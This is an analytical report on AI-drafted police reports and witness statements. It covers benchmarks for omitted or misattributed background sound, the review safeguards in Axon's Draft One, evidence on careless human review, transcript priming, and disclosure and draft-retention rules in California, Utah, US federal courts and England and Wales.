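*CARES* (Gibier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) tests for omissions in summaries. It uses 10,000 artificial conversations between two people, with added everyday sounds that each have a known effect on the speakers. Some sounds took over the conversation, some were mentioned in passing, some interrupted a speaker who never named them, and some had no effect. Six audio-language models wrote 200-word summaries of 1,000 of the conversations.

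The best model mentioned only 22.2% of the sounds that had taken over the conversation, 1.6% of those that had interrupted someone without being named, and 3.3% of those nobody had reacted to. A system that received only a transcript mentioned 16.5% of the sounds that had taken over the conversation, a higher share than five of the six models that received the audio. In a police recording, a bang that makes a witness stop mid-sentence could be important, and these models would very probably leave it out. However, the summaries were short and the instructions didn't ask for evidence of an incident, so a more specific request might work better. *SCENEBench* (2026) found that models seldom mentioned background sounds when asked to describe a recording but did much better when asked about them directly.

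*CARES* plants sounds but no speech. *DuplexAct* (2026) includes background speech and checks that an assistant's next reply doesn't quote it, answer it or treat it as relevant. This check is close to a false-report rate, but it is for live conversation, where ignoring background speech is always the right response, while a summarizer sometimes has to report it.

Tests of commercial medical scribes have also included interruptions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found that all six products left out noise that wasn't speech, but only one effectively filtered out interruptions and unrelated conversation. It graded the products on a scale from poor to excellent and didn't count errors. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* describes a February 2025 trial of two scribes at a US Veterans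 Health Administration simulation centre. Some scenes included noisy intrusions by third parties, but the researchers assessed the overall quality of the notes. The audit that found failures in nearly a third of scribe notes counted statements with the wrong source, but didn't compare versions with and without background speech.

Some tests of question-answering models also add sounds or captions, but they don't measure whether the model traces statements to the right source. Sun and colleagues' Influence Rate and Answer Flip count changed answers without checking whether the added sound appears in them. The Hallucination Resistance Rate for false captions counts correct multiple-choice answers.

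Testers could build most of the missing benchmark from existing parts. They could add background speech they had scripted to the matched consultations of Jiang and colleagues, and use the method in *CARES* for adding events of known importance. The main expense would be having people read thousands of summaries. Human readers would be needed because an AI judge that can't distinguish speech on a television from a witness's speech would miss the errors the test is meant to find.

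## AI-drafted reports used as evidence

An officer who signs an AI-drafted report takes responsibility for every sentence in it, including any that came from a television. Police reports are often the only official account of an incident, as the civil liberties organization ACLU (2024) points out, and they are central to deciding guilt and punishment. If the threat from the television drama in the constructed example stayed in the signed report, a prosecutor might file a more serious charge because of it, and the man at the door might plead guilty before anyone replayed the recording.

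An absurd error is less likely to get that far. Most officers would delete a sentence saying that a colleague had turned into a frog, but nobody has an obvious reason to check a threat that fits the story.

Courts normally test a doubtful statement by questioning the person who made it. A language model can't testify, so an officer has to remember the event well enough to vouch for the draft. The other side needs the recording to test the officer's account.

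US federal evidence rules already favor recordings over descriptions of them. Under Rule 1002, a party that wants to prove what a recording contains must normally produce the recording. Rule 1006 allows summaries of recordings too long to examine conveniently in court, but the party offering the summary must let the other parties examine the originals. These protections are weaker in practice because most criminal cases end without a trial.

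*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) examines the risks of language models in English and Welsh policing. A false detail added to a witness statement could make a weak case look strong enough for a charge. It could also ruin a strong case if the defense discovered it and used it to question the witness's reliability. More than 90% of criminal cases in England and Wales finish in magistrates' courts, where the same people decide whether evidence is admissible and whether the defendant is guilty. They may therefore have to disregard a statement they have already heard.

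### What Draft One requires of the officer

The Park Record described Draft One's main safeguards in December 2025, and Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, gives the details. Officers still have to complete or delete the gaps marked INSERT. Before it writes the report, the software can now also analyze the transcript and suggest missing details for the officer to add by typing or speaking.

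These suggestions come from the same transcript as the draft, so a line from the television could affect them too. For example, a question about what else the man had said about coming back would imply that he had made the threat.

An optional setting adds obvious errors to each draft, which the officer must remove before copying or submitting the text. Axon's examples include a spy network of trained squirrels and a convict who must walk the plank in a community pool. Because officers can recognize such errors without the recording, the setting shows whether they read the draft but not whether they compared it with the recording.

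The setting could even hide a real error. An officer used to deleting inserted mentions of squirrels would probably assume a frog was another inserted error and not realize that the draft had included audio from a television. Plausible inserted errors, such as a wrong street name, would better test whether officers review drafts carefully, but they would also expose officers to more false details about events they may have to testify about.

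Departments can also require officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, or just warn officers who change fewer. Moving words around and adding text in an INSERT gap count towards the total, but deleting the inserted errors doesn't. In a 400-word draft with a 10% minimum, an officer could meet the requirement by filling ten gaps with four words each and leave every sentence the software had completed, including the false threat, unchanged.

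The officer must type their name under an acknowledgement before copying or submitting the whole draft. In the default wording, which departments can change, the officer states that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events" and agrees to testify to its accuracy if needed. However, the officer can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, without signing.

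An officer can honestly sign such a statement about events they remember. But a report may also include things the officer barely noticed, such as a remark from the next room. For those, the officer has to replay the recording or trust the draft.

Draft One makes replaying fairly easy by showing the recording and transcript beside the text, but some users may not be able to play the recording. By default, people in a user role newly created by a department can read transcripts but not play footage, and they can still generate drafts if the department gives them access to Draft One. Someone with only a transcript can't hear that a threat came from a loudspeaker.

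By default, Draft One doesn't write reports on felonies or incidents that led to an arrest, though departments can allow both. A disturbance call without an arrest would pass this filter, but its report could still lead to an arrest the next day. If an officer changes the incident details to get around the filter, the audit trail records both attempts.

The audit trail also records who generated a draft, which recordings they used and whether they added narration, but it doesn't link individual sentences to parts of a recording. It omits the officer's typed notes and narration because Axon doesn't store them. In Axon's own records software, the draft can also include information from fields the officer has already filled in on the report form. A false sentence might therefore come from the transcript, a note or a form, and the audit trail couldn't show which.

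Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see and to repeat people's answers, since the camera picks up its wearer's voice best. This could also help preserve information about sources. If an officer said "that's just the television," the transcript would include that source's role, and the language model could use it. But when an officer repeats an answer, the officer's paraphrase may replace the witness's own words in the report.

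The Park Record gives fewer details about Code Four. Like Draft One, Code Four lets officers choose between a basic synopsis and a detailed account. The newspaper doesn't mention inserted errors or compulsory gaps in Code Four, but the software may still have them. Because Code Four uses video, it might let an officer check visual details that Draft One leaves blank, but the model could also misread signs and screens in the footage.

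### How careful review affects the time saved

Axon and Code Four both claim in their advertising that officers spend up to 40% of their time writing reports. Sever, the Heber City police chief, told The Park Record that a sergeant took eight minutes to finish a report that would have taken an hour. If the recording was longer than eight minutes, the sergeant can't have replayed all of it at normal speed. To save that much time, an officer has to remember the call well or trust the draft.

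The sheriff's office in neighboring Summit County had a less impressive result. Six patrol deputies tried Draft One for 90 days with the inserted errors turned on, but didn't use it for major incidents or possible felonies. Sergeant Skyler Talbot thought the setting was necessary to make sure deputies read their drafts, but finding and removing the errors took up some of the time saved. In November 2025 the office decided not to keep the product. Talbot said paying for it wasn't "fiscally responsible", though the office might reconsider as the technology develops.

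Heber City had the inserted errors turned off, and Sever hadn't known the setting existed. His department was leaning towards Code Four, partly because of the price. He estimated that Code Four would cost $6,000 to $8,000 a year and Draft One about $30,000, which would have needed the city council's approval.

Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and also decided against it. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025), a reprint of an EFF article, quotes the deputy chief, who had hoped for significant time savings and found none. Officers spent much of the time they had gained reviewing the drafts. They also had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud. The article cites a separate study of Draft One that found no real time savings either.

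The experiences of Heber City, Summit County and Anchorage are not controlled comparisons. Heber City's eight-minute report is one anecdote, and Anchorage tested a 2024 version of the software. Still, Summit County and Anchorage both lost time to reviewing drafts, as one would expect if checking a draft properly takes work. A department that buys the software to save time therefore has a reason to leave the stricter settings off.

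### Whether several reviewers catch more errors

Sever responds to worries about careless officers by saying that other people check their work. A supervisor must review each report for completeness and accuracy before signing it. The records department then checks the reports and often sends them back. An officer who kept submitting unreviewed drafts would face discipline and possibly dismissal.

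Sever also argues that the software gives every report the same level of detail, while an officer with ten reports to write may leave things out. This is reasonable, since a human-written report can also be wrong or incomplete.

But the extra reviewers help only if they can detect errors the officer missed. If three people each miss 70% of false statements, independently of one another, about 34% will get past all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If they all tend to miss the same plausible statements, the figure could be as high as 70%. A supervisor who reads only the report might spot a contradiction or a missing date, but probably not the television threat.

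An experiment in medicine gives some idea of how often careful professionals miss errors in AI drafts. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 doctors to answer simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Most of the doctors missed any given error, and the doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

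Police might catch more or fewer errors than the doctors did. An officer was at the scene and may remember that nobody made a threat, while the doctors were answering messages about people they had never met. But a police report is longer than a message to a patient, and the officer may write it at the end of a tiring shift. The small study can't be used to estimate an error rate for police, but it is good evidence that requiring a professional to approve a draft doesn't ensure a thorough check. A July 2025 analysis from the California Assembly also warned that officers might trust drafts too much and review them less critically.

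David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defense lawyers, told The Park Record that he expects some officers to cut their review to a few seconds. He also said that people who compare notes tend to absorb each other's observations into their own memories, and that an officer could do the same with a draft. The officer might then testify sincerely about something only the software had reported, and careful reading could make this more likely.

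If the officer in the constructed example read that the man had threatened to return, the sentence would seem familiar because the officer had heard those words in the room. By the trial, the officer might remember the resident repeating the threat, and cross-examination would reveal no obvious lie. An officer could reduce this risk by writing down or dictating a short account before seeing the draft. Draft One can already work from an officer's narration, but Axon doesn't store it, so the department would have to keep its own copy.

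Ferguson's other objections concern the defense's work. A report in an officer's own words can reveal the officer's biases, which an AI draft might hide. Defense lawyers who know that AI wrote a report would also have to check even its basic details against the footage, adding to public defenders' workload. Some of that extra work would be useful, because the footage would also expose errors in reports written by people, but it moves part of the checking from the police to the defense.

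The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, avoided these problems by telling police not to use AI tools for narrative reports at all.

### How a transcript changes what people hear

Replaying the recording is a less reliable way to check a doubtful sentence if the listener has already read the transcript. The phonetician Helen Fraser has long studied this problem in criminal cases. In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (2011), Fraser, Stevenson and Marks played listeners an emergency call from a New Zealand murder case. A detective believed he had heard a confession in the call. Listeners rarely heard one until the researchers suggested the words. Many then heard the suggested words, and some still heard them after the researchers gave them reasons for doubt.

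Fraser and others call this effect priming. Unclear speech can be interpreted in several ways, and a suggested interpretation guides the listener towards sounds that match it. The listener doesn't feel influenced, because the words now seem to be in the recording. A judge who plays the audio to check a disputed transcript can be misled in the same way as a police officer.

Draft One shows the transcript beside the recording, which makes it easy to find a passage but hard to listen to it without being influenced by the transcript. A reviewer could listen to an important or unclear passage and write down what they hear before reading the transcript. This would take too long for a whole recording, but it seems worthwhile for a threat or a confession.

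Fraser's experiments concern words that are hard to make out. In the constructed example, the television line could be clear, and the mistake would be about who said it. A reviewer who reads "Resident" beside the line might likewise hear the resident's voice, especially if two women were speaking, but the crisis-call experiment didn't test this.

Automatic transcripts of poor recordings are a likely source of misleading suggestions. The linguist Debbie Loakes compared several speech recognizers in *Automatic Speech Recognition and the Transcription of Indistinct Forensic Audio* (2024). Some made no errors on a good recording, but the best system, Whisper, got only about half of the speech right on a poor one resembling a covert police recording. Newer recognizers may do better, and body-camera sound is often clearer. Draft One marks files with poor audio as not recommended, but a generally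 clear recording can still contain a few unclear seconds that decide a case.

Even a correctly transcribed word can mislead without its context. EFF gives the example of a person who says "yeah" while an officer is talking, just to show they are listening. An AI-drafted report could present this as agreement or even a confession. Someone checking the draft against the transcript would find the word there, but would need the sound and timing to judge what it meant.

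### Keeping the first draft

Until December 2025, the opposing party often could not find out what the software had written before the officer edited it, because Axon had deliberately designed Draft One not to keep its drafts. Once the officer closed the window, the only record of which sentences the software had written was the officer's memory.

Axon (2025) then released a feature for keeping original drafts to US state and local police in December 2025, explaining that new laws required it. The feature is off by default. The Park Record's statement that Draft One doesn't retain the original was therefore accurate when the newspaper described the trials, but whether it still holds depends on how each department configures the software.

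The stored draft is the version the officer sees before inserting it into the report. The software adds deliberate errors later, so a reviewer who finds a frog or a squirrel in a stored draft can tell that the language model produced it and that it wasn't planted.

A lawyer could also compare the stored draft with the signed report. If both contain the television threat, the software introduced it and the officer failed to remove it. If only the report contains it, the officer added it or obtained it from somewhere else. Axon doesn't save the edited versions in between, so the comparison shows the overall change but not the order of the edits or the time spent on them.

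To find out why the software wrote a particular sentence, an investigator would need not only the saved draft but also the recording, the transcript, the officer's notes and ideally the exact version of the model. A newer model might produce a different draft from the same recording, which would show that the account is unstable but not how the original error arose.

Departments also need to keep the draft long enough. A setting in Draft One deletes stored drafts when the department deletes the associated footage. Axon warns against using it where a department must keep reports longer than recordings.

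### What California and Utah require

California's law, *Penal Code section 13663*, is the more demanding of the two. In force since January 2026, it covers reports that AI writes fully or partly from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. Each report must name the AI program and include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. That is a stronger promise than Axon's default wording, which refers to the officer's recollection.

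The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings the draft was based on. A California department that uses Draft One therefore has to turn on the retention setting itself.

The law treats only the signed report, not the drafts, as the officer's statement. If the first draft describes a threat that never happened, a defense lawyer would probably have trouble presenting it as the officer's words, but could use the draft to argue that the threat came from the software. The California Senate press release about the bill quotes Kate Chatfield, who leads the state's public defenders' association, as saying, "Too often, police narratives become the default truth." Keeping the draft gives the defense a way to challenge the police narrative.

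Even so, the law doesn't require anyone to link a statement to the part of the recording that supports it. A record that identifies a two-hour video would satisfy the law, although a lawyer might then have to search the whole video for one remark. The section also leaves the retention period for the footage to other rules and local policies, so the only recording that would show whether a draft was right could be deleted before the draft is.

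Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is shorter and took effect on 7 May 2025, before the frog story became public. A report written with generative AI must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they read it and reviewed it for accuracy. Each police agency also needs a policy that lists permitted tools and uses and explains why review is important. The rule remains in the 2026 state code as Utah Legislature's *Use of generative artificial intelligence by law enforcement* (2026). Unlike California, Utah doesn't require agencies to keep the first draft or a record of the footage used.

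One version of the Utah Legislature's bill *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required agencies to publish which safeguards each AI tool offered and whether officers had to use them. These safeguards included inserted errors, minimum edits and limits on types of crime. A police chief writing that policy would have had to learn that the inserted-error setting existed. However, failure to comply would not have kept the resulting report out of court.

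According to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the Senate approved the bill by 28 votes to none in February. The House didn't pass it, and it went back to the Senate for filing on 6 March.

### Machine-generated evidence in federal court

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 addresses a different situation, in which a party offers a machine's output without an expert to explain it. The federal judiciary took public comment on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. Under the usual timetable, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027.

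The proposal would apply to machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A court could admit the output only if it met Rule 702's reliability standard for human experts, which requires enough facts or data, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods to the case. The proposal would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

If a prosecutor offered an AI summary of body-camera footage as evidence of what happened, a judge might ask how well the system distinguishes participants' speech from a television in the background. A planted-content test on similar recordings would measure this much better than citation scores would.

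It is less clear whether Rule 707 would affect an ordinary police report. Once an officer signs the draft, the prosecution can treat it as the officer's account and call the officer to testify. Federal hearsay rules already limit the use of police reports against criminal defendants at trial, but a report can influence the charge and plea negotiations long before then. The proposal would also bind only federal courts, while most local police cases go through state courts. It would not require anyone to disclose AI use to readers, keep drafts or trace statements to a recording.

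### England and Wales

Police in England and Wales have general principles for AI but few specific rules about AI-drafted evidence. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2023) calls for forces to be transparent and accountable, among other things. Calder and colleagues also found that the guidance was mostly high-level and left a gap on practical risks to cases. They identified 17 such risks across 15 possible uses of language models, and illustrated them with 42 examples of how a case could go wrong.

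Hertfordshire's police force has already tried a tool called ADA that writes witness statements in the standard format. An evaluation compared ADA's statements with ones written by people, but the two sets came from different interviews. The evaluation therefore can't show whether ADA added or lost details that a human writer would have handled correctly.

When AI drafts a witness statement, the witness, rather than a police officer, signs it and declares that it is true. The witness may never hear the recording, and may trust the police to have written down what they said correctly. If the software has removed an "I think", the witness might not notice until a lawyer asks about it in court.

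The code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 offers some protection. It requires police to keep draft witness statements whose content differs from the final version. The code doesn't mention AI, but its wording seems to cover a draft that a language model wrote and a witness corrected. The rule would therefore make such corrections easier to discover, provided the software saved the draft.

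The table compares the four sets of rules.

| | Disclose AI use in the document | Keep the first draft | Trace each statement to the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Yes, for as long as the report | No, only identify the footage used |
| Utah | Yes | No | No |
| Proposed Federal Rule 707 | No | No | No |
| England and Wales | No specific rule, only a general principle of transparency | Yes for witness statements, if the draft differs from the final version | No |

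Tracing is technically possible, at least for the words. Axon's release notes from December 2025 describe Brief One, a separate tool that summarizes transcripts for lawyers and police and lets them select a key moment and jump to that point in the recording. A similar link in a police report would let a defense lawyer jump from the alleged threat to 21:14:13 and listen for the television. If the link also had a source label, the lawyer would know what to listen for.

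Police can also lose this information when they export a transcript. The same release notes describe a download option that produces plain text without speakers or timestamps.
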